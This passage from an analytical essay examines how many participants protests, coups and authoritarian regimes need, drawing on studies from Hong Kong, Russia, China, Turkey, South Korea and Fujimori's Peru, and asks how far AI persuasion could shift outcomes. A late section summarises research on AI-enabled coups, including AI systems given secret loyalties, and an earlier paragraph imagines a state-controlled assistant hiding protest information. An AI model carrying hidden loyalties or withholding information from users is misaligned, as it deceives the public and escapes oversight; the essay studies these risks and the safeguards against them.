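Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is free riding, the problem Lichbach described. The students also expected a bigger march to be more likely to provoke a crackdown. And some may have wanted to show how committed they were, which is easier in a small march. The researchers expect the opposite pattern in a single, decisive protest that will either bring down a dictator or end in defeat, so their result does not refute the cascade model. But it does mean that advertising a huge turnout could keep some supporters at home.

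Friends have a different effect from strangers. When Bursztyn and colleagues paid students to attend the 2017 march, they also varied how many people in each group of classmates received the offer. A year later, with no money on offer, the students who had received it were about five percentage points more likely to march than the others. The effect appeared only in groups where at least half the students had received the offer, and was about three points where half had and about eight where three quarters had. Students in the three-quarters groups were also more likely to make politically active friends, and more than 40 percent of those who planned to attend in 2018 did so. Bursztyn and colleagues found no compelling evidence that changes in political beliefs explained the effect.

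A chatbot that texts strangers would rarely reach half of anyone's friends. If it talks to a random 1 percent of people, a student who talks to it has an 87 percent chance of being the only one in her group of 15 who does. The Hong Kong evidence suggests that she might go to one protest but is unlikely to keep going. An organiser would do better to work through whole classes, churches or workplaces, as unions have long done.

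These students were also unusually political. Bursztyn and colleagues reported in a 2019 draft that about 45 percent of their sample had taken part in the Umbrella Revolution, the mass protests of 2014, compared with under 5 percent of Hong Kong's population. The marches in both experiments were legal and peaceful, so even these results are weak evidence of what people will do when they expect the police to shoot.

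### A social network and the Russian protests of 2011

Evidence from a more repressive country also suggests that organisation matters more than opinion. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether the social network VK caused more people to join the protests that followed Russia's fraudulent parliamentary election in December 2011. This is hard to establish because cities with many VK users might have protested anyway.

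To get around this, they used chance differences in how the network first spread. Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006 after studying at Saint Petersburg State University, and his fellow students were its first users. They brought in friends and relatives back home, so cities that happened to send more students to the university while Durov was there later had more VK users. The researchers estimated that 10 percent more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest there by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent.

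The researchers conclude that VK increased protest mainly by helping people who were already dissatisfied to coordinate, not by turning people against the government. In cities where more people used VK, support for the government was higher, and in a survey weeks before the election, residents were less likely to say they were ready to protest. Two other findings support the coordination explanation. Protests were rarer in large cities whose residents were split between VK and Facebook, although users of both could read about the fraud. VK also had an effect only in cities where enough people used it.

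VK probably did increase protest, but the 4.6 points and 19 percent are rough estimates. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*, reports that the original paper used wrong coordinates for 58 of its 625 cities. With the right ones, the original method was too weak to estimate VK's effect. The researchers replaced straight-line distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg with driving distances and say that the results are qualitatively unchanged. This is a reasonable repair, since students probably travelled by road, but they chose it after seeing the problem. One simpler result did not depend on the repair. Cities that had sent more students to the university in Durov's years were more likely to have protests.

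### Keeping people at home

Anything that keeps people from marching can help a ruler. Opponents have to get people to do something tiring and perhaps dangerous on a particular day, whereas the ruler only needs them to stay away, as most people do anyway.

Argument alone would still be a poor way to shrink a protest that people have already decided to join. To cut a protest from 3.5 percent of the population to 2 percent, a government would have to dissuade 43 of every 100 people who planned to attend, and these are its most determined opponents. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, chatbots that tried to discourage people from voting had no detectable effect. Discouraging people from marching may be easier, because a government that intends to use force can truthfully warn them of danger, while the people in the experiment had nothing to fear.

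Acting before people learn about each other is more efficient. In Granovetter's first crowd, a government that stopped one person from seeing the broken window would keep 99 people from rioting without changing anyone's mind.

The Chinese government seems to work on this principle. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors could remove them, and later checked which had disappeared. Posts that harshly criticised the government or its leaders were no more likely to be removed than others. The censors targeted posts about events where people were gathering or might gather, even when the posts supported the government. They also removed a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had sent people rushing to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident. In a later experiment, the researchers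 published their own posts and again found that the censors removed those about collective action. If Enikolopov and colleagues are right about Russia, this is a shrewd policy, because it lets people complain while making it harder for them to meet.

The Chinese government also distracts people. In a 2017 study based partly on leaked emails from a local propaganda office, King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. The writers, mostly government employees, seldom argued with critics. They praised the country and its revolutionary history, often in bursts when a protest seemed possible. These posts don't have to persuade anyone if they get people to talk about something else.

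AI would make such posts cheaper. Chen and colleagues spent about five cents on computing per conversation. At that price, 448 million posts a year would cost about $22 million, and a short post should cost far less than a conversation. China already has the staff to do this by hand, so the saving matters more to a small government without such staff, or to a party or company.

Evidence that AI-written propaganda works comes mainly from studies of foreign influence. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) showed Americans articles from real covert propaganda campaigns, or articles on the same themes written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 24 percent of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the originals and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's versions. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked website that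 had begun to use AI for its articles, and found that it published more without becoming less persuasive. Both studies measured opinions, not whether anyone stayed away from a protest.

A government's attempt to discourage protest could also backfire. In Hong Kong, the students who learned that the march would be smaller than they thought became more likely to attend, so an official claim that hardly anyone is coming might bring out the most committed protesters. Warning that a huge crowd will force the police to respond might work better.

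A government that controlled a widely used AI assistant might not need persuasive messages to reduce protest. The assistant could omit a march when asked about the weekend's events, or decline to say where it starts. None of the AI experiments described here tested withholding information in this way, but it would interfere with the coordination that VK seems to have made easier.

Such control has limits, even in China. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Ürümqi, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns and shared videos faster than the censors could delete them. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks. The protests were probably only part of the reason, because the virus was already spreading out of control and the cost of the lockdowns was mounting.

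## How many people a coup needs

A few soldiers can also overthrow a government without an election or a crowd. On 12 April 1980, 17 soldiers led by Master Sergeant Samuel Doe killed Liberia's president, William Tolbert, and took over a country of nearly two million people. The rest of Liberia's armed forces, which had about 5,000 members, far outnumbered them but let the coup stand.

A persuader would need something different from each group in a coup. Plotters agree to the plan in advance and risk their lives on it. Active troops carry it out, sometimes without knowing it is a coup. The much larger number of other soldiers, police and officials only have to stand aside.

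### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, and 227 of them (49.7 percent) succeeded. The success rate was close to half in every region with many attempts, from 46 percent in the Middle East to 56 percent in Asia.

Newer counts agree that about half of coup attempts succeed. *Coups and Regimes*, which uses the October 2024 version of Powell and Thyne's data, gives 491 attempts and 245 successes. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, counted only coups by military officers and required the plotters to hold power for ten days instead of seven. They found 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, and 229 successes.

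Coup attempts fell from between eight and nine a year before 2000 to three a year afterwards in Albrecht and colleagues' data. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) point out in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* that the success rate has stayed fairly stable.

A plot succeeds less than half the time, because these data include only open attempts. Powell and Thyne dropped 167 reported events in which nobody had openly moved against the leader, such as an alleged plot in Haiti in 2000 that ended with the arrest of eight senior police officers. Leaving these out is sensible because governments invent some plots as an excuse for repression, but others must have been real. If three real plots collapsed for every one that became an attempt, only one plot in eight would succeed. Attempts are also few and often succeed, which *Coups and Regimes* takes as a sign that people who expect to fail seldom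 start.

### Generals, colonels and sergeants

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh sorted coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 by their leaders' rank. Albrecht and colleagues instead asked whether the leaders already belonged to the political elite, for example as defence minister, head of the army or member of a ruling military council.

| Who led the attempt | Share that succeeded |
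|---|---|
| Top of the military, usually generals (Singh) | 68% |
| Middle, from major to colonel (Singh) | 41% |
| Bottom, from private to captain (Singh) | 28% |
| Officers inside the political elite (Albrecht and colleagues) | 76% |
| Officers outside it (Albrecht and colleagues) | 29% |

A coup leader's rank does not determine whether he is classed as an insider. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he led coups in Egypt in 1952 and 1954, but Albrecht and colleagues class the first as a coup by outsiders and the second as a coup by insiders, because by 1954 he sat on the ruling council.

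One likely reason for the gap is that a general has fewer people to persuade. A general's subordinates can join a coup by obeying orders as usual, while a sergeant's followers have to disobey theirs. Sutton (2016), reviewing Singh's book, offers the simpler explanation that higher rank brings control of more troops and weapons. Senior officers may also be better at judging when an attempt is hopeless. The success rates alone don't show which of these explanations hold.

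Support from high-level officers does not guarantee success either. The Soviet coup of 1991 had the support of all of them but collapsed within days, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that Singh leaves the coups of the 1920s and 1930s out of his data and takes seven of his eight detailed case studies from Ghana.

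Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said they had backed the side they expected to win, whatever their own politics. Changing an officer's opinion of the government may therefore do little unless it also changes what he expects other officers to do.

Opinion outside the army seems to matter even less. The reviewer in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* had once called another coup attempt in Lesotho unlikely because surveys showed that an overwhelming majority there rejected military rule, but later called this reasoning "totally wrong". On this evidence, a chatbot that made the public more supportive of military government would make a coup only slightly more likely.

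### How many soldiers took part

Reliable numbers of participants are rare. Here are five cases for which reasonable estimates exist.

| Attempt | Leaders | Active participants | Share of forces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 1936 | Captains and lieutenants | More than 1,000 | About 0.5% of the army | Failed |
| Ghana, February 1966 | A colonel and a major | 500 to 600 | 5 to 6% of the army | Succeeded |
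| Haiti, April 1970 | A coast guard colonel | 118 | 1.8% | Failed |
| Liberia, April 1980 | A master sergeant | 17 | 0.3% | Succeeded |
| Turkey, July 2016 | Disputed | 8,651 | 1.5% | Failed |

Every attempt in the table involved a small minority of the forces. The attempts with the smallest and largest shares succeeded, and the three in between failed. The five cases were chosen because somebody counted the participants, so they are not a fair sample, but they do show that coups have no equivalent of the 3.5 percent figure.

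The percentages are rough. The Haitian figure comes from the appendix on failed coups in *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*. The 118 were the crews of three coast guard ships, equal to 1.8 percent of the roughly 6,400 men the American embassy counted in the regular forces in 1977, but nearly a third of the navy, as the coast guard was later called. The regular forces mattered little, because the president relied on special units and a private militia, which the 6,400 leaves out.

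In Baker and colleagues' model, an attempt succeeds if the share of possible participants who join equals or exceeds the government's strength. Any attempt succeeds against a government with a strength of zero, while a government with a strength above 1 survives even if everyone joins. Persuading more people to take part can change the outcome only when the strength is between those values, and plotters do not know it exactly.

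The latest figures are no more reliable. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital fought for several hours against forces loyal to the military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). State media reported "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). That number comes from the winning side, and it is unclear whether the event was a coup attempt. Powell and Thyne have provisionally listed it as one, while The National called it a mutiny, which is a revolt against commanders that need not target the country's leader.

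### Turkey, 2016

Within two weeks of the attempt on 15 July 2016, the Turkish general staff announced that 8,651 people had taken part. About a third of them were privates and cadets, many of whom later told courts that they had thought they were on an exercise. The number of plotters was certainly far smaller. If 8,651 people had known of the plan, and each had only a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would have been about one in 6,000.

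Accounts disagree about who led the coup. CDA Institute's *Vimy Paper 37* (2022) attributes it to a group of senior officers, while Esen and Gumuscu (2017) describe the leaders as midlevel officers, unlike the top generals behind most earlier Turkish coups. War on the Rocks reported soon afterwards that 103 of the country's 358 generals and admirals were under arrest, or 29 percent, compared with 1.5 percent of the armed forces as a whole. Either support for the coup was concentrated at the top or the government arrested many uninvolved officers, and probably both.

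The plotters lacked the people they most needed. They tried to persuade and then to force the chief of staff, Hulusi Akar, to join them, but he refused, according to The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed*. Cagaptay and Jeffrey write that the plot had significant backing only in the air force and the gendarmerie, a military police force, and no real support in the army, which makes up 65 percent of the armed forces.

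Civilians played a part too. Esen and Gumuscu say that for the first time in modern Turkish history a civilian government called on its own supporters to stop a coup. Orbach also thinks the crowds mattered, and counts them as evidence against Singh's view that street protest rarely stops a coup that would otherwise succeed. We can't know whether the coup would have succeeded with more senior leaders or without the crowds, so it is unclear which factor decided the outcome.

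The failed coup then helped President Erdoğan entrench himself. MERIP's *Turkey in a Tailspin* (2016) reported that the government had dismissed 47,188 civilian employees, more than five for every soldier officially counted as taking part in the coup attempt. They included staff of Turkish Airlines and Istanbul's City Theater. Nine months after the attempt, under a state of emergency, a referendum gave Erdoğan new powers.

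### South Korea, December 2024

Powell and Thyne's counts leave out self-coups, so their success rate does not apply to Yoon Suk Yeol, who was already president of South Korea. He declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, with the support of his defence minister. The decree that followed banned all political activity, including parliament's. Prosecutors later counted about 1,600 soldiers, or about 0.3 percent of the armed forces, and about 3,100 police officers who took part.

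South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of parliament demand it. Parliament has 300 members, so 151 votes were needed. By about one in the morning 190 members had reached the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law, 172 from the opposition and 18 from Yoon's own party. Yoon agreed to lift it at about half past four, six hours after declaring it.

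The resolution passed with 190 votes, 39 more than it needed, so it would have failed only if at least 40 of those members, about one in five, had been absent. It would have passed without any votes from Yoon's party, because opposition members alone cast 21 more than it needed. Arguments were unlikely to keep 40 determined opponents at home that night.

Force might have stopped the vote, but using it depended on a few commanders. The head of the army's special forces testified that Yoon had ordered him to have lawmakers dragged out of the chamber, and that he did not carry out the order. Yoon denied giving it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who did their duties half-heartedly. Inaction helps the plotters in most coups, but here it helped parliament because Yoon needed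 soldiers and police to act.

His removal depended on several small groups in turn.

| Decision | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End martial law, 4 December | 151 of 300 lawmakers | 190 |
| Impeach Yoon, 7 December | 200 of 300 lawmakers | Only 195 took part, so the vote was void |
| Impeach Yoon, 14 December | 200 of 300 lawmakers | 204 |
| Remove him from office, 4 April 2025 | 6 judges | 8 of 8 |

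The opposition had 192 seats, so it needed eight members of Yoon's party to impeach him. Three of the party's 108 members took part in the first vote, and at least 12 voted for impeachment in the second. The result therefore changed within a week because at least nine members who had skipped the first vote supported impeachment.

### When particular people must all agree

Coup plotters may need to persuade particular people, whereas a campaigner who fails to persuade one voter can try another. In Haiti in 1989, according to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, four junior officers kidnapped the ruler, Prosper Avril, but his guards rescued him. The officers offered the presidency to Major General Herard Abraham, and the attempt collapsed when he refused. During the 1936 revolt in Japan, nobody could replace the emperor. Orbach writes that some undecided officers had begun to consider joining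 the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt.

If a plot needs five such people, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of agreeing, all five agree about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). If a very persuasive message raises each person's chance to 60 percent, all five agree about 8 percent of the time (0.6^5).

| People who must all agree | Joint chance if each has 50% | Joint chance if each has 60% |
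|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 3% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A message that raises support by ten percentage points adds 100,000 votes among a million voters, but on average only half a supporter among five officers. It more than doubles the plot's chance of success, but the plot still fails 92 times in 100.

The same ten-point increase has a larger effect if the five people are already nearly willing. Raising each person's chance of agreeing from 85 to 95 percent raises the chance that all five agree from 44 to 77 percent. So a persuasive message could matter in a plot that was already close to agreement, but it would hardly ever create one.

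The calculation also assumes that the five decide separately. Officers who trust each other may decide together, and if they always made the same choice, the chance of getting all five would be 50 percent before the message and 60 percent after it. A plot also doesn't always depend on particular individuals. If any five of ten officers would do, the chance of getting enough rises from 62 to 83 percent when each officer's chance of joining rises from 50 to 60 percent. Real plots presumably fall between these cases, and an outsider can't tell where.

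### When one person can end it

Approaching more people makes it more likely that someone will report the plot. If each person has a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 82 percent with 10 people, 36 percent with 50 (0.98^50), and less than 2 percent with 200.

A small change in each person's chance of reporting has a large effect on secrecy. If something lowered that chance from 2 percent to 1 percent, all 50 would keep the secret 61 percent of the time instead of 36. If a clumsy approach raised it to 4 percent, they would keep the secret only 13 percent of the time. An experiment would need thousands of participants to detect a drop from 2 percent to 1 percent.

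This makes mass persuasion nearly useless to plotters. A political campaign can text a million voters, hear nothing from 99 percent of them and still gain a few hundred votes. At the same 2 percent rate, anyone who invited a thousand officers to join a coup could expect about 20 of them to report it. A chatbot's main advantage over human persuaders is that it can talk to everyone at once, which doesn't help people plotting in secret.

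A sitting president needs less secrecy, because he can give his orders openly and call them lawful. A persuader working for the government could therefore address every soldier in the country, for instance arguing that a court ruling does not bind the army. This is probably a more realistic use of AI persuasion than recruiting plotters, although the soldiers would know who was speaking and could hear other views.

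### What the persuasion experiments can't show

No published experiment seems to have measured whether an AI conversation can persuade military officers or officials to join, or refuse to join, an illegal seizure of power. Researchers could hardly test this ethically with a real plot, and officers asked about a hypothetical one would have good reason not to answer honestly.

The AI experiments tested online volunteers, who could change their minds about a policy or sign a petition at no risk. Someone deciding whether to join a coup may be executed if he chooses wrongly. He has also spent his career in an institution that punishes disobedience, and he probably knows more about the army than the chatbot does.

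The closest experiments on officials concern lawful and fairly uncontroversial decisions. In Brazil, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their towns became about ten percentage points more likely to send such letters. So officials respond to information, but sending a letter that raises money is very different from joining a coup.

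The effect on officers could still be above zero despite the difference in stakes. Real plotters do persuade people, usually people they have known for years, and an AI could conceivably help them prepare for those conversations. But the experiments provide no estimate to replace the invented 50 and 60 percent.

### Replacing people instead of persuading them

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could also make a coup easier by reducing the number of people who have to agree. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse, and that check would weaken or disappear if AI systems could do their work.

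Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy military and government AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone involved in building the systems could give them a secret loyalty that remains after others begin to use them. Or a few people, for example at a leading AI company, could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at weapons development, strategy and hacking. They point out that a coup would require automating only part of an army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest stood aside. The shares in Ghana and Liberia are consistent with that.

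The arithmetic supports their concern. If each person has a 50 percent chance of agreeing, reducing the number who must agree from five to two raises the chance that all of them agree from 3 to 25 percent. To reach 25 percent by persuasion alone, a plotter would have to raise each of the five people's chances to 76 percent. Reducing the number of people who know about the plan from 50 to ten raises the chance of secrecy from 36 to 82 percent. Replacing collaborators with machines would therefore help a plotter more than any persuasion effect measured so far, if the machines could do the collaborators' jobs.

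That condition is the weakest part of the argument when applied to the present. An army made up mostly of people can still stop a small automated force, and state officials can still refuse to work for whoever controls it. Even automated units need people to supply and repair them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with systems more capable than today's, so this objection is more about when the danger arises than whether it does.

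Earlier military machines also did not make coups more common. Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022), in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, compared armies between 1979 and 2019 and found fewer coups where there were more tanks and armoured vehicles per soldier. They argue that officers are deterred because a coup that turned into a fight between heavily armed units would be very destructive. Officers who are content with their equipment may also have less reason to rebel. But part of the deterrent is the risk to tank crews, who may also refuse to fire on their comrades. Autonomous weapons have no crew, so the finding offers only limited reassurance about them.

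Anyone who gave an AI system a secret loyalty would also risk exposure. If 20 engineers had to know, and each had a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the secret would be kept about two times in three. Even then, inspectors might find the loyalty in the system itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and making sure that no single person controls the most capable ones. Refusal could be an unusually strong safeguard because copies of one model tend to behave alike. A plotter who wants a thousand soldiers can look for willing ones, but if one copy of a model refuses, the other 999 probably will too. This similarity would also help a plotter who had managed to change the model, since no copy would be likely to report the plot.

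## How many supporters a ruler must keep

People who seize a government can run it only if soldiers, officials and judges keep cooperating. An elected leader who wants to escape the limits on the office needs their cooperation too. How many supporters a ruler needs, and what keeps them loyal, depends largely on how the country chooses its leaders.

The best-known attempt to count the supporters a ruler needs is selectorate theory, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003). It describes every political system by the sizes of its selectorate, S, and its winning coalition, W. The winning coalition is the group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Everyone in the selectorate has some chance of joining the coalition and sharing in the leader's favours. If enough coalition members defect to a rival and the leader can't quickly replace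 them, the rival takes over.

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives examples of selectorates and winning coalitions. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it was close to the whole adult population, since almost anyone had a tiny chance of rising to prominence. Every adult could vote in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, but he stayed in power through the Republican Guard and his own clan. Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992 was the 43 percent of voters who chose him or, strictly, only as many of them as he needed to beat George Bush's 38 percent.

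### The same budget for 100 people and for a million

Suppose an autocrat and an elected president each govern a country of two million voters and have $100 million a year to spend on staying in office. The autocrat needs the support of 100 people, and the president needs about a million.

If each leader splits the $100 million equally among supporters, each of the autocrat's gets $1 million and each of the president's gets $100. Suppose either leader could instead spend the money on clinics worth $150 a year to every voter. The president's supporters would prefer the clinics, and the autocrat's would prefer the cash. So even if both leaders care only about keeping their jobs, the president builds clinics and the autocrat hands out cash.

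The autocrat can also keep her supporters loyal without paying them the full amount. Suppose she keeps half the money and pays each of her 100 supporters $500,000 a year. A rival with the same budget could offer them $1 million each for the first year. But once in power, he could fill his coalition with any 100 of the two million voters, so a defector has about one chance in 20,000 of keeping a place. Over ten years, a loyal supporter would receive $5 million, while a defector would receive $1 million plus an expected $50 in each later year.

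If the president kept half the money, her supporters would get $50 each. A rival could offer them $100 in the first year, and since any new president needs half the voters, a defector could expect $50 in each later year. Defecting pays better, so the president has to spend the money.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this the loyalty norm, and it is strongest when W is small and S is large. It explains why a ruler might like universal suffrage with rigged elections, which gives her two million possible replacements for anyone who disappoints her. Her supporters would prefer that only 200 families could hold office, because each supporter would then have an even chance of a place among the next ruler's supporters, and the current ruler would have to pay them nearly everything.

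The example's weak point is that it treats supporters as interchangeable. A general who commands the troops around the capital has a far better than one-in-20,000 chance of being useful to the next ruler, so he is much harder to keep loyal than the arithmetic implies.

### Does the size of the coalition matter in practice?

Nobody can count a winning coalition directly, so *The Logic of Political Survival* estimated W and S from existing ratings of democracy. Its measure of W was therefore closely correlated with democracy (0.8). *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that the book's attempt to separate the two was flawed. Before comparing countries, the book removed from the democracy score everything that score shared with coalition size, so its analysis attributed any effect of the shared part to coalition size alone.

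Clarke and Stone corrected this and recalculated 70 results. In 28 of them, the effect of coalition size was no longer distinguishable from zero, and in five it was significant in the opposite direction. For example, the book had estimated that people live nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, and Clarke and Stone found that estimate to be more than four times too high.

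Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*. They accepted the statistical point and ran new tests without the faulty step. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private benefits. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a better measure from V-Dem, a database of ratings by country experts, and found that it generally explained government policy better than eight common indicators of regime type. These are reasonable answers, though both come from the theory's creators.

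*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of the theory's use for autocracies, raises an objection that better data would not fix. Where a country has no formal rules for changing its leader, or nobody follows them, it is unclear who belongs to either group. This is a problem because those are the countries where a handful of supporters matters most.

Recent evidence also suggests that a small coalition is not the safest one. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) uses data from 1789 to 2020 to estimate how likely regimes were to collapse in the following year. For an otherwise average regime, the predicted chance was about 10 percent if it relied on one social group and under 4 percent if it relied on ten or more. If those risks stayed constant, 35 percent of the narrow regimes and at least 66 percent of the broad ones would survive ten years. The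 paper counts any group whose withdrawal would seriously weaken the regime, which is a wider measure than W. Both findings can therefore be right if a ruler who needs only a few people is still safer with many more.

In these data, larger coalitions reduced the risk of popular uprisings but not of coups. *Coups* (2025), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution that extends selectorate theory, offers one reason why the relationship between coalition size and coups may not be simple. In its model, coups are most likely when the coalition is near the size at which its members gain least, which is small or intermediate. An autocrat with $100 million to distribute can give 100 supporters $1 million each, but 10,000 supporters only $10,000 each, and with 10,000 she still has little reason to build clinics. Those 10,000 supporters get neither large payments nor good government, so they have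 the most to gain from a change.

### What Peru's government paid

Records of what a ruler's supporters cost are rare, but Peru's secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, demanded receipts for his bribes and filmed himself paying them. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido 2004) uses these records to list the prices he paid from 1998 to 2000, his last years in power.

Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won the presidency in 1990 and put Montesinos in charge of the intelligence service. Fujimori became popular after inflation fell and the police captured the leader of the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. In 1992 he closed Congress and suspended the constitution. He won re-election in 1995 and won a third term in May 2000, in a vote that many people considered rigged.

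His party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress that year, ten short of a majority. Montesinos bought 12 opposition members who switched to Fujimori's party and five more who stayed in the opposition and informed on their colleagues. Most of the switchers received $10,000 to $20,000 a month, compared with about $9,000 in official pay and expenses. One held out for three weeks and got $50,000. The switchers signed a receipt, a request to join Fujimori's party and a promise to support it. In one surviving example, the member also promises to take instructions directly from Montesinos.

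He bought enough votes to have 63 when he needed only 61, probably so that no single member could demand more money by threatening to leave.

Controlling the courts took even fewer people. Three of the five Supreme Court judges could decide a case, and in the lower courts Montesinos had some power to send sensitive cases to friendly judges. From 1995 the government could dismiss judges it classed as "provisional", and by 1997 provisional judges made up 73 percent of the judiciary. The judges on the elections board let Fujimori run for a third term despite the constitutional limit.

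| Group | Whom Montesinos had to win over | Usual price per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition legislators | Any 10 of 69 | $10,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court, and some in lower courts | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000 (a rough estimate) |
| Television owners | Every widely watched channel | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest | Over $3 million |

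The total was about $3.5 million a month, or 13 cents for each of Peru's 28 million people. At the $48 per vote that Chen and colleagues estimated for a chatbot in the United States, one month's total would be enough to persuade a little over 70,000 people.

He rewarded the armed forces mainly with promotions. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy.

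### Why the broadcasters cost most

Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have impressed them. But McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains a hundredfold difference, since the channels were deep in debt. They give two other reasons for the difference.

Montesinos could replace a legislator who refused his offer, but not a television channel. If each of the 69 opposition members had a 15 percent chance of accepting, he would have found at least ten willing members about 60 percent of the time. If each of five channel owners had an 80 percent chance of accepting, all five would have agreed only about a third of the time (0.8^5). One refusal could have ruined the plan, because that channel could have broadcast whatever the others left out. Each owner could therefore demand a large share of what Montesinos stood to gain.

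The other reason is that television could bring people out to protest. Viewers of a popular channel learn the news and also know that many others have heard it, which matters because many people will protest only if they expect others to join them. Montesinos was unconcerned about the respected newspaper *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, while Channel 4 reached two million people.

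Montesinos's contract with Channel 2 let him review its news programmes before they aired and barred it from mentioning any candidate without his written approval. He had first tried to bribe its previous majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, who later said that he had refused $19 million. In 1997, after the channel reported on the torture of intelligence agents and on Montesinos's income, the government stripped Ivcher of his citizenship, and a judge gave control to more obedient shareholders. This silenced the channel but drew more attention than bribery, leading to demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation by the US House of Representatives.

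### One video

On 14 September 2000, an opposition congressman showed journalists a video of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had removed the video from his office.

Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, aired the video first. The channel belonged to *El Comercio* and was the one private broadcaster that Montesinos had not bought. It showed the video repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. Montesinos warned the other owners that if he went down, they would too. Their stations began showing the video anyway, perhaps because so many people already knew about it. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

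More than 1,600 people had dealt with Montesinos. If each had a one in a thousand chance of exposing him in a given year, the secret would survive the year about one time in five (0.999^1600). The recordings were supposed to make exposure less likely, because they incriminated everyone who appeared in them. But he could not release them without incriminating himself, and the threat to do so lost its force once the public had seen him paying a bribe.

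Publicity doesn't always bring a government down. Also in 2000, a Ukrainian opposition politician released recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma ordered officials to harass his opponents and manipulate the vote. Thousands protested, and Kuchma waited until they stopped. McMillan and Zoido point out that Peru's economy was doing badly, that the rigged election had already brought people into the streets, and that a film of a bribe is harder to deny than a written accusation. The video therefore probably only had to prompt people who were already close to acting, as in Granovetter's model of crowds.

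### Popular rulers and the people who know better

Fujimori's government spent most of its bribe money on controlling what the public saw, even though the army's top commanders supported him. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that many recent dictators likewise rule by convincing people that they are competent instead of terrorising them.

*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models a public that can't tell directly whether its ruler is competent. People judge him by their living standards, state propaganda and what a small informed minority reports through independent media, and they overthrow him if they decide he is incompetent. He can invest in propaganda, censor the media, buy the minority's silence or equip the police, but the money comes out of the living standards by which people judge him. Guriev and Treisman add that violent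 repression is counterproductive because it damages his image as a capable leader.

Such a ruler has to stay popular with millions of people and keep a much smaller number quiet. Even the smaller group can be too large to bribe. If 1 percent of Peruvians had known enough to embarrass the government, paying each of them $10,000 a month would have cost $2.8 billion a month. Montesinos spent about a thousandth of that on the channels through which they might have reached everyone else.

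If AI makes propaganda cheaper, a ruler could spend the savings on bribes or on raising living standards. But propaganda competes with what people notice for themselves, like prices and wages, which a chatbot can do little to change.

### Argument against money, fear and shared interest

Montesinos tried to keep people loyal in several ways at once. He usually paid in monthly instalments, so that anyone who betrayed him would lose the later payments. Payment works on people who disagree with a ruler, but it has to continue, and a rival may offer more.

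Threats take little effort until someone defies them, but carrying them out can do the ruler serious harm, as the Ivcher affair showed. Shared interest can keep supporters loyal without money or fear. An officer who owes his rank to the ruler will probably lose it under the next one, so he has his own reasons to defend her, but only while he expects her to win.

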